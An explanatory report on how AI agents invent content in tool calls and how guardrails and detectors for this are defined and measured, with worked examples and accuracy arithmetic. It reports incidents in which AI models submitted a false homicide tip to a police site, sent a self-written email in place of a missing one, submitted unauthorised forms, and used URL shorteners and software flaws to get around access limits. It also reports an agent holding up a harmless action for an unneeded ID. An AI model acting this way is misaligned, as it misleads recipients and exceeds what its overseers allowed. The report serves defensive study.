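# Detecting invented content in AI agents' actions, and measuring how well the detectors work

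## What counts as invented content in an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, usually over many steps. It can search a mailbox, send an email, add a task to a tracker or submit a form. Agents sometimes invent content in these actions, for example by emailing a recipient nobody named or adding a task nobody agreed to. Researchers call invented output from language models "hallucination". A chatbot's hallucination usually does harm only if a reader believes it, but an agent's takes effect as soon as the software runs the action, even if nobody has read it.

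Developers try to catch such content with guardrails, which are checks outside the agent's decision that can stop an output before it takes effect. Some guardrails are rules in code that compare the action with source data. Others use a second language model as a judge, or read signals from inside the agent's neural network. Measuring how well a guardrail works requires counting the inventions it catches and the valid actions it stops. Both counts depend on what "invented" means, and researchers disagree about that even though they use the same terms.

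### From request to tool call

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a description of each available tool, including a schema, a formal list of the fields to fill in and the type of value each field takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and a value, called an argument, for each field. The developer's application runs the requested operation and sends the result back to the model, which then either writes another call or finishes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* both describe this cycle.

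A guardrail can inspect every recipient, date and sentence in a tool call after the application receives the call and before it runs it. This is usually possible for emails and tasks, because they usually go through tools that the developer's own code runs. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers and have normally finished by the time the application sees the call, so the application normally can't check those calls first. When one response contains several calls, a guardrail can hold back one and let the others through.

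Another reason to check before execution is that the next agent to read the tracker will treat an invented task there as data, and a check that trusts the tracker will pass anything built on that task. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), describes errors that spread and accumulate across an agent's steps in this way.

### A worked example

Priya Nair manages a client account at a small software firm. On Tuesday 1 December 2026 she and her colleague Tom Reyes meet Elena Ruiz of Harbour Foods, the client. Afterwards Priya asks her agent to send the meeting notes to the client team and log the follow-ups. The agent fetches the transcript and Priya's contact list.

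| Line | Speaker | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elena | The export still drops the last column. |
| 2 | Tom | I'll send you a corrected file by Friday. |
| 3 | Elena | Thanks. Some training for the warehouse staff would help one day, too. |
| 4 | Priya | It might. I think that's everything. |

| Contact | Address | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Ruiz | elena.ruiz@harbourfoods.example | Client team |
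| Marcus Bell | marcus.bell@harbourfoods.example | Client team |
| Dana Okafor | dana.okafor@brightline.example | Outside lawyers |
| Tom Reyes | tom.reyes@ourfirm.example | Colleagues |

The agent then writes three calls:

```
send_email(
  to = ["elena.ruiz@harbourfoods.example",
        "marcus.bell@harbourfoods.example",
        "sofia.marin@harbourfoods.example"],
  cc = ["dana.okafor@brightline.example"],
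  subject = "Notes from our meeting on 1 December",
  body = "Hello all, thank you for joining this morning.
          Tom will send a corrected export file by Friday.")

create_task(
  title = "Send corrected export file to Harbour Foods",
  owner = "Tom Reyes", due = "2026-12-04", priority = "normal")

create_task(
  title = "Arrange training for warehouse staff",
  owner = "Tom Reyes", due = "2026-12-11", priority = "normal")
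```

Elena's and Marcus's addresses are supported, because Priya asked for the client team and the contact list shows who is in it. The date 2026-12-04 is not in the source data, but it is validly derived, because Tom said "Friday" on Tuesday, December 1.

Sofia Marin is an invented recipient. She is not in the contacts and nobody mentioned her; the address just follows Harbour Foods' naming pattern. Dana Okafor is a real contact, but nobody asked for Dana to be included. Including Dana is arguably the worse error, because the email to Sofia may bounce while the copy to Dana will arrive. The training task is an invented action item. Elena mused about training, but nobody took it on or set a date. A check that only looks for matching words could easily let this task through, because the transcript does mention training.

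### Four questions about one value

When developers and researchers say that an agent "made up" an argument, they may mean that it failed any of four different tests.

The first property is whether the value is well formed. Every argument in the example passes this test. Software can enforce this property completely. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guarantees that the model will not omit a required field or choose a value outside a fixed list of options. Developers can mistake this for protection against invented values. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* has an entry for when the model "invents tool parameters", but it lists only two symptoms, a parameter that the schema lacks and a value outside the permitted list. Neither fix would stop the email to Sofia Marin. Strict formatting may even make invention somewhat more likely. In OpenAI's strict mode, the developer must mark every field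 as required and can make one optional only by allowing an empty value. If the developer forgets to do that for the due date, the model has no valid way to leave it blank.

A value can have the right format and still refer to nothing that exists. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for manufacturing data that was asked for defect trends at a factory's bonding station. The agent filled in a plausible but fabricated identifier, the query returned zero rows, and the agent concluded that the station had no defects. In a controlled follow-up with 72 tool calls and free-text fields, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values. Checking each value against the list of real identifiers would expose this kind of error. In Priya's case, a lookup in the contact list would flag Sofia, though a person missing from the list may still exist.

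The same lookup would pass Dana, because it checks whether a value exists, not whether anything supports using it. A case study in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference. A user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist but does not name the company. The agent picks Apple, looks up the symbol, and adds AAPL. The symbol is real and correctly formatted, but the user never supplied it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that stock and leaves Apple on the list.

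Finally, whether a detail is supported is a separate question from whether it is true. If a Sofia Marin joined the client team yesterday and Priya would have wanted her included, the agent guessed correctly but had no basis for the guess. If the transcription software turned "Thursday" into "Friday", the due date is supported but wrong. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite for voice agents. When separate software transcribes the caller's speech, it judges the language model against the transcript, because the model never had access to the audio. It separately tests whether the final database matches the expected state, because an agent can reach the right end state with fabrications along the way.

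| Value in the example | Well formed? | Exists? | Supported? | True to what people wanted or agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena as recipient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Due date 2026-12-04 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by derivation | Yes, if the transcript is right |
| Sofia as recipient | Yes | Not in the contacts | No | Unknown |
| Dana in copy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training task | Yes | Its owner and date do | No | No |

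### The definition

The third question defines invented content. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) state it most precisely in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*. They judge an argument strictly against the dialogue, so a plausible or even factually correct value "remains a hallucination if the user never provided it, explicitly or implicitly". They treat pure format errors separately. If the user asks for "tomorrow" and the agent writes "tomorrow" where the tool expects a date, the agent has understood the request but used the wrong format.

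Their labelling method illustrates the definition. A simulated user has a hidden goal, say a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027, and reveals it bit by bit. A list marks each argument 1 if the user has revealed it and 0 if not. After the user says "I want to fly to Sydney", the destination is 1, and the origin and date are 0. If the agent now writes a booking call with any date, the label is "ungrounded", even if the date is 26 March.

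Correct guesses count as hallucinations because the agent may not be lucky next time, and because a check that runs before the action usually has access only to the source data, not to the truth. The definition is weakest where it depends on what the user specified implicitly. The automatic labels agreed with a human's in 89% of cases, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trace many of the failures to tracking these implicit specifications.

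To cover actions like Priya's, the definition has to count earlier tool results, documents and records as source data, along with the user's words. Priya never dictated Elena's address, for example; it came from a contact list. Invented content is then anything that neither appears in the source data nor validly follows from them. The agent's own earlier remarks do not count as source data, because otherwise it could mention Sofia without support in one step and cite that remark as a source in the next.

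This is much narrower than some uses of "agent hallucination". Lin and colleagues apply the term to "fictitious or erroneous operations" in general, including flawed plans and misread surroundings. A hallucination rate under their definition therefore measures something different from a rate under Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's.

### Boundary cases

Sofia Marin is an easy case under any of these rules, but the priority "normal" in the task calls is harder. Nobody mentioned priority, yet most people would consider "normal" a sensible default and would be annoyed if the system stopped to ask.

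*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest definition. The paper trains a critic for tool-using agents, and its prompt for labelling the training data accepts only values that appear verbatim in the allowed sources. The prompt excludes common sense, typical defaults and "obvious" values, and treats any doubtful value as hallucinated. Read literally, this rule would flag the date that Tom's "Friday" implies. It also seems inconsistent with another prompt in the same paper, which gives an agent a sample answer that infers Fahrenheit because San Francisco is in the USA.

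*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) has a somewhat softer rule in its instructions to agents. They may use only evidence from the request or earlier results, may never invent a missing value, and may convert a verified value into another form only where a hint requires it. For example, an agent may turn "Friday" into a date if the developer has included a hint that requires it.

The rubric from Bogavelli and colleagues is far more permissive and the most detailed. It exempts standard defaults, date conversion, simple arithmetic on earlier results, and unambiguous mappings such as "Chicago O'Hare" to the airport code ORD. It allows an inferred category when the user's intent clearly supports it. An agent may also retry a failed lookup with easily confused letters swapped, because the new spelling is still based on something the caller said. The rubric has a separate category for silently choosing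 between two possible readings of a request, so if Priya had two colleagues called Tom, picking one without asking would not count as fabricating an argument. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) also allows reasonable defaults and flags only clear fabrications.

Applied to Priya's calls, the four wordings give these verdicts:

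| Value | Saeidi and colleagues | Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | Bogavelli and colleagues | Zangooei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia as recipient | Invented | Invented | Invented | Invented |
| Priority "normal" | Invented | Invented | Accepted, if standard for the tool | Accepted |
| 2026-12-04 from "Friday" | Invented | Supported | Supported | Supported |

Suppose a check stops the first task call because of its priority. That is a correct catch under the two stricter rules, but a false positive (a sound item wrongly flagged) under the other two. A published false-positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced the labels. Off-the-shelf judges add to the problem because, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, they apply whatever boundary they learned in training, which rarely matches the one a deployment needs.

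Some benchmarks score agents partly on whether the values they fill in are correct. When a request lacks a required value, *UniACE* (2026) accepts a clarifying question, a reasonable default or a correct inference from context, and counts a wrong inference as a failure. This is a fair way to score how useful an agent is, but it doesn't work as a definition of invention, because the verdict on an inference can depend on whether it turned out to be correct.

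A value can also be only partly supported. If a user says "2 PM" and the tool expects a full date and time, the agent may keep the hour and fabricate the day. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that their detector sometimes missed such values.

An agent told to send an email about some topic has to write a subject and body that the user never supplied. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh report that their detector flags such text as ungrounded, although human judges might accept it, but does not flag the output of a summarising task. Priya's email falls between these two cases. The most workable approach is probably to check the claims and leave the wording to the agent. "Tom will send a corrected export file by Friday" is supported by line 2 of the transcript. One recipient of "Thank you for joining this morning" is Marcus Bell, who does not speak in the transcript and may not have been there. Some annotators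 would call that a harmless courtesy and others a false statement to a client, and neither group is clearly wrong.

Whether content is invented is a separate question from how severe the fault is. Bogavelli and colleagues rate conversations from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (no issue). A fabricated value in a call that changes a record gets a 1 even if the call succeeds, and one in a lookup that fails harmlessly gets a 2. Raising the passing rating from 2 to 3 lowers the share of conversations that pass from 56.4% to 24.4% across the same 12 voice systems. The ratings also cover other faults, such as policy violations and misreported results, so the gap is not all due to invented arguments.

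### What a guardrail can do with a flagged call

The most drastic response to a flag is to block the call, so that the application never runs it. This does no harm if the flag was right, but if it was wrong, Priya's clients don't get their notes. Unless the application reports the block, she may not find out until they complain.

Asking the user makes more sense where only the user knows the answer, as with Dana Okafor, whom Priya might conceivably have wanted to copy in. But each question takes some of her attention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) documents agents asking both too little and too much. Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a chart record although critical details were missing, in one case from a sentence that visibly broke off. An Opus model, given a fully specified order number, held up a harmless action by asking for a customer account ID that the task did not require. According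 to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Opus is more likely to ask when a required value is missing, while Sonnet might infer a reasonable one. A guardrail that sends questions to the user therefore adds to however many the agent already asks.

The application can also return the call to the agent with a reason. Applications can already send the model an error in place of a normal result, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. Saeidi and colleagues build their system around this response, with a critic that sends its rationale back to the agent so that the agent revises the action before anything runs. The content of the message matters too. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compare a bare notice that the system has blocked a hallucination with one that names the argument at fault. A message such as "Sofia Marin is not in the contact list" gives the agent something to correct, though it may respond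 by guessing another name.

The mildest option is to log the verdict and let the call run, which engineers call shadow mode when it's done on live traffic. The notes would still reach Dana, but the team can see how often the check would have stopped a sound email before they let it block any.

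## Incidents and logs of agents acting on invented content

Published incidents show how an agent passes on invented content, who receives it and who eventually notices, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers have to count cases in logs, which so far works best when the invented content causes an error message.

### The Philadelphia homicide tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about a real unsolved homicide through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia Police Department website. Anthropic was running an automated test, and no witness had asked the model to submit a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report, which described the model's task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of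 those pages had a police tip form.

The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

A format check would have passed this, since the form accepted it. So would a lookup of the homicide and the street, because both were real. Only "the description" referred to nothing, and a lookup of names and addresses doesn't test phrases like that. Checking whether the content was supported would have exposed the invention, because neither the task nor the page gave the model any sighting to report. Checking whether it was true would also have worked, and would have needed no investigation, because a language model can't have been on a Philadelphia street to see anything.

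Even so, a language model judging the call might have let it through. The task was to make up examples, and Anthropic's view is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content". A judge given the task instructions as part of its source data could reasonably have classified the text as samples the developer had ordered. Sample text in a form is harmless until it is submitted, but then the reader takes it for testimony. A check on this action therefore had to consider where the text was going as well as what it was based on. The instructions were not much help because they barred logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and anything destructive, but not form submissions in general. To block the submission, a guardrail enforcing them would have had to classify a false witness statement as "destructive".

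The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic came across the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. This was 72 days after the submission, so logging the agent's actions had not been enough to get the tip noticed promptly. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on 8 October according to a note in Anthropic's own report, and went public on 9 October.

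Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts the incidents into four categories, not all of which involve invented content. Only one, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, concerns what an agent sends to someone. The others concern access: running commands through a software flaw, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits on fetching pages. Even the form category is mixed. The Associated Press mentions a second case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. This action was unauthorised, but it counts as invention only if the model made up what it put in the forms, and the Associated Press does not report that it did.

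Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked all the described cases when the company tested it on them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the designers already knew the cases, there were few of them, and the result doesn't show how many legitimate form submissions the tooling would also block. Anthropic seems to recognise that the problem is not solved, since it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works reliably.

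### A missing email

Another case is closer to ordinary office work, though much less detail about it is public. Someone asked Claude Opus 4.6, also an Anthropic model, to forward an email that turned out to be missing, and the model reportedly wrote an email itself and sent it. The report is attributed to the model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each model release, so the company's own testers presumably saw it.

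Whether a lookup would catch this depends on the tools. If the agent has to use a forwarding tool that requires the ID of a stored message, the lookup fails and there is nothing to forward. If it can switch to a general tool like the `send_email` in Priya's example, no field refers to the missing message. If the recipient is also the person the user named, only the body is invented, and a rule that checks addresses will pass the call. Comparing the body with the mailbox would expose the invention. A cruder comparison of the action with the request might too, since the agent wrote a new message when the user had asked it to forward one.

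This resembles the behaviour that *AgentAbstain* documented in Gemini 3 Flash, which forwarded an email although critical details were missing. In both cases the agent completed the task despite a missing input. Anthropic uses "persistence" for a related pattern, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. It applied the term to most of the behaviours in its October report, but not to this email.

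### The intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept it. CNN revealed this in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relays more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had a chatbot combine public information with secret signals intelligence on the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. Aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review showed that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

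There is less evidence for the interception plan than for the Philadelphia tip. There is no published log or official report, and the account rests on a CNN report, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), that cites four sources it describes as familiar with the episode. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

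The chatbot only produced text, which a person then circulated, so this was not strictly an agent's action. But the incident bears on a popular remedy, which is to have a human approve an agent's actions. An analyst and an unknown number of readers saw the report before the operation, and aircraft were still launched. Most of those readers probably had the finished report but not the manifest. A human reviewer without the source data has the same problem as a guardrail without it. A review eventually caught the error, late but before the boarding.

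The ship and its manifest were real, so confirming that they existed would not have exposed the error. The claim about the cargo was unsupported, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether the chatbot made up an item or misunderstood what a real one was for. Matching words against the manifest would catch a made-up item but not a misunderstood one, which takes some knowledge of nuclear components to catch.

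| Case | Well formed? | Exists? | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide tip | Yes | The case and street do; the "description" does not | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 email | Presumably | The original email does not | No | Unknown |
| Report on the ship | Yes | The ship and manifest do | No | No, according to CNN's sources |

None of these cases gives a rate, because the tip occurred in an unknown number of test runs and the other two have no denominator either. The count of incidents is also unreliable. The tip became public only because Anthropic kept logs, looked through them and published what it found, whereas an invented task in a small firm's tracker will probably never be reported in the news. Duplicate coverage can also inflate the count. At least eight outlets covered the tip, all drawing on the same accounts from Anthropic and the police, so a tally of news stories would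 count that one event many times.

### Counting errors in 120,801 tool calls

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does give the total needed to calculate a rate. The paper is mainly about a rule-based detector, but it opens with a study of logs from coding agents, which fix software by reading files, editing them and running commands.

Their definition compares each call with the state of the workspace just before it runs. For a proposed action $a$, let $\phi(a)$ be the set of conditions that must hold for the action to work, for example that a certain file exists. For a condition $p$ and a workspace state $s$, let $\psi(p,s)$ be the result of testing whether $p$ holds. The violated conditions are then

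$$H(a,s) = \{\,p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p,s) = \text{false}\,\}$$

and the call counts as hallucinated if this set contains anything. In one of their examples, an agent tries to import `env` from a module that only offers `Env`. In another, it imports `textual.src` although the folders are arranged as `src/textual`.

The logs came from a public corpus of 80,036 runs by SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on real issues from Python projects. For each issue, Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run. Automatic rules then picked out two kinds of candidates: commands that failed when they ran, and editor commands that the harness (the software that carries out the agent's calls) rejected. Two of the researchers checked every candidate against the exact workspace state and the run's history, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 4,715 hallucinated calls among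 the failed commands and 4,880 among the rejected ones.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,560 | 838 | 4,398 |
| Tool calls | 107,308 | 13,493 | 120,801 |
| Hallucinated calls | 8,760 | 835 | 9,595 |
| Share of calls hallucinated | 8.2% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Share of runs with at least one | 46.6% | 32.3% | 43.9% |
| Average number in an affected run | 5.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

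The 43.9% of runs and the 7.9% of calls describe the same data. For a guardrail that checks each call, the relevant rate is 7.9%. The 43.9% also depends on the makeup of the researchers' sample, in which 81% of runs were failures. With equal numbers of failed and successful runs, it would have been about 39%.

The errors are heavily clustered within runs. The average failed run had 30 calls. If every run were that long and each call had an independent 8.2% chance of being hallucinated, over 90% of failed runs would contain at least one hallucinated call. The real figure is about half that. Clustering is most extreme among calls that broke a tool's schema, with 1,220 errors in 101 runs, or about twelve each. Presumably an agent that has misunderstood a tool keeps misusing it in the same way. For testing a detector, a thousand errors from a hundred runs therefore provide much less information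 than a thousand unrelated ones.

Hallucinated calls are more common in failed runs, but the table doesn't establish that they cause the failures. Failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones, so they had more opportunities for error, and the gap between the two groups is smaller per call than per run. Shan and colleagues report that the pattern also holds among issues that have both a failed and a successful run, so harder issues can't be the whole explanation. But an agent that is already on the wrong track may both guess more and fail more, and we can't tell from the logs whether this happened or the guesses caused the failure.

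### Types of error

| Error | Share of hallucinated calls | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path in an editor command | 36.2% | 946 |
| Import or package not available | 24.5% | 689 |
| Function or other symbol not available | 17.5% | 471 |
| Arguments that break the tool's schema | 12.7% | 101 |
| Wrong file, path or working directory in a command | 7.2% | 249 |
| Wrong editor state, such as a line number out of range | 2.0% | 131 |
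| Wrong dependency or runtime version | 0.04% | 1 |

More than 85% of the errors concern files or Python names, and most of these refer to something that doesn't exist. Another 13% are errors of form. No category covers existing files that the agent had no reason to touch, the coding equivalent of copying in Dana Okafor.

The definition also covers some calls that contain no invented content. If a bug report names a file that somebody has since moved, and the agent tries to open it, the call is hallucinated by the formula because the condition is false, even though the source data supports the path. Agents may also import a package just to find out whether it's installed, as programmers do. Calling this quick check a hallucination when it returns an error seems harsh. The annotators had the full history of each run and may have excluded some of these calls, but the formula doesn't require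 them to.

The annotators agreed on 95.6% of calls, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.869. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Shan and colleagues give these figures in their discussion of error types, over the 9,595 confirmed calls, but the figures may describe the yes-or-no decision on whether a candidate call was hallucinated. Together, the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 66%, whereas two people sorting calls into these seven types in these proportions would agree by chance only about 24% of the time. Either way, the annotators had an easy version of the task, because every candidate had already failed and the error was often enough to decide. This kappa doesn't show how well annotators would agree on harder questions, such as whether anyone agreed to train Elena's warehouse staff.

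### The cost of recovering

Shan and colleagues also traced 1,606 episodes to measure how hallucinated calls affect the agent. Each episode started with a hallucinated command and, if the agent recovered, ended when it successfully ran the intended command with the right file, module or symbol. They left out the rejected editor commands because agents rarely repeat those in the same form.

Agents recovered in 1,120 episodes. The median recovery took 3 steps and 22,400 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Recoveries used 39.3 million tokens in total, an average of about 35,000 each, so some must have used far more than the median. In the other 30.3% of episodes, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps, and failed the task. Those 18 steps can't all be attributed to the invented content, since the agent may have been pursuing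 an approach that would have failed anyway.

All these cases only wasted effort, so they are mild compared with the incidents. A missing file produces an error, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself, whereas the Philadelphia form produced no error to prompt a correction.

### Inventions that run without an error

The study's method cannot find a case like that one, because only failed or rejected calls became candidates. The annotators could remove calls from the list but could not add ones that had run without errors. The method would probably find nothing in the three calls that Priya's agent wrote. The tracker would accept both tasks, since they have valid fields and a real owner, and the mail server would accept the email. Dana's copy would be delivered. Sofia's might bounce later, but the bounce would arrive as a new message in Priya's inbox, not as an error from the tool.

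The 7.9% is therefore best read as the rate of one visible kind of error, in one coding agent, on one set of Python projects. A different agent or a newer model could have a quite different rate. The 43% from *The Semantic Training Gap* doesn't contradict the 7.9%, because that experiment used fields that invited guessing and counted only identifiers, while Shan and colleagues counted every call an agent made, including the many that are hard to get wrong. Neither figure estimates the rate for emails or action items.

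Besides the 9,595 confirmed cases, the logs contain 111,206 other calls. If just 8.6% of these other calls contained an invention that caused no error, the true total would be double the published one, and the study's results would have been the same. To find out how many did, researchers would have to draw calls at random, whether or not they failed, and compare each with its source data. This is slow when inventions are rare. At a rate of 1%, annotators would read about a hundred calls for every invention they found.

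## The arithmetic of accuracy and false alarms

Inventions are rare, so counting them takes a long time and a detector's flags are harder to trust. When nearly every call is sound, even a small error rate on sound calls can produce more false alarms than correct flags. A detector that did well on a test set full of inventions may do much worse in use, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

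### One detector and 100,000 calls

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh report that a detector that reads the agent's internal signals flags 38.7% of invented calls and 1% of sound ones. Suppose it checks 100,000 calls, of which 2% are invented (an assumed rate).

| | Invented | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 774 true positives (TP) | 980 false positives (FP) | 1,754 |
| Passed | 1,226 false negatives (FN) | 97,020 true negatives (TN) | 98,246 |
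| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

All the usual metrics except AUROC come from these four counts. The last column below shows the same detector on traffic in which 35% of calls are invented, the same share as in the researchers' test set.

| Metric | Formula | 2% invented | 35% invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
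| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 44.1% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all calls | 97.8% | 77.9% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The false-positive rate is the share of sound calls that are flagged, which is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. The 980 false alarms are 1% of the sound calls but 56% of the flags, so a team can correctly report "1% false positives" while a user correctly finds that most warnings are mistaken.

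Accuracy is nearly useless here. A check that never flags anything is right about 98.0% of these calls, which beats the detector.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ignores the sound calls that the check correctly passes. At a base rate of 35%, a check that flags every call has an F1 of 0.52, almost as high as the detector's 0.55. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports the same problem in tests of ways to decide whether a recommended product or film exists in a catalogue. Calling every title real gave an F1 of 0.782, higher than the F1 of one of the fuzzy-matching rules.

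*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing LLM judges because it doesn't change with the base rate. The metric is equivalent to Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The argument holds for the paper's aim of comparing how often different models misbehave, but it works less well for a guardrail. A detector with 68.7% recall and a 31% false-positive rate has the same balanced accuracy as the detector in the example, but it would stop 30,380 sound calls instead of 980.

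Many detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a call counts as flagged. AUROC measures how well the scores rank calls, without fixing a threshold:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\text{invented}} > S_{\text{sound}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\text{invented}} = S_{\text{sound}})$$

Here each $S$ is the score of a call drawn at random from that group. AUROC is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, most of which are too high for a guardrail. The detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.966 but misses 61% of inventions at a 1% false-positive rate.

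### Precision depends on the base rate

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. Among $N$ calls there are $\pi N$ invented ones, of which the detector flags $R\pi N$, and $(1-\pi)N$ sound ones, of which it flags $F(1-\pi)N$. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

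$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

In the example, $R/F$ is 38.7, so a flag makes the odds that a call is invented 38.7 times higher. At a base rate of 35%, the odds go from 0.54 to 20.8, and about 95% of flags are right. At 2%, the odds go from 0.02 to 0.79, and about 44% of flags are right. Below a base rate of about 2.5%, most flags are false alarms.

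In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) did this calculation for language models that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. The table shows two of these verifiers alongside the detector from the example. Their tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

| Share of flags that are right, by base rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
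| Example detector (recall 38.7%, false-positive rate 1%) | 16% | 28% | 44% | 67% | 81% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on references (90.6%, 15.4%) | 2.9% | 5.6% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 39.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on references (91.1%, 70.2%) | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 35.7% |

Kim and colleagues measured these rates on a set in which 54% of the references were hallucinated, and about 87% of Opus 4.7's flags were right. If 2% were hallucinated, which they consider realistic for a conference, roughly nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. Ranking the verifiers by precision gives the same order at every base rate, because the order depends only on $R/F$. A benchmark with an unrealistic mix of items can therefore still show which of two detectors is more precise, but not how precise either will be in use.

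One remedy is to report precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, uses 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in deployed systems. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. By the formula above, a monitor with 75% recall can meet this standard only if its false-positive rate is at most 2.8%. If only 2% of cases were bad, a monitor at that limit would have a precision of about 35%.

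This arithmetic assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in use. Both depend on what the items are like, though not on the base rate itself. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 76% of those from 2024–2025, many of which were too recent for its training data. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. With the same benchmark and prompt, Opus 4.7's rate still rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, which they attribute to changes in the hosted service. When a company agent handles new clients and projects, a detector could plausibly flag them wrongly, as GPT-5.1 did with new papers.

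### From arguments to calls to runs

An agent makes many calls in one run, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags a sound call with probability $F$, independently each time, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ sound calls is

$$1-(1-F)^n$$

If a detector has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on each call, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a run of 50 calls is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. To keep that chance at 1% for the whole run, the false alarm rate per call would have to be about 0.02%.

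The assumption that false alarms are independent is convenient but probably wrong. If the check doesn't recognise a new supplier's address, it may flag every email to that supplier, so false alarms are concentrated in a few runs. Without the independence assumption, a false-alarm rate of 1% per call implies only that between 1% and 50% of 50-call runs contain a false alarm. The share is 1% if every call in an affected run is falsely flagged, and 50% if no run has more than one false alarm. Developers have to measure whole runs to find out where a system falls in that range.

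Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, control the false-alarm rate per run directly. A second model scores the agent's progress after each step. For every successful run in a calibration set, they record the most suspicious score from any step. They then set the threshold so that, with high confidence, no more than a chosen share of successful runs would ever cross it. This works for any sequence of scores, but they get better results by first converting the scores into the ratio of their likelihood in failing runs to their likelihood in successful runs.

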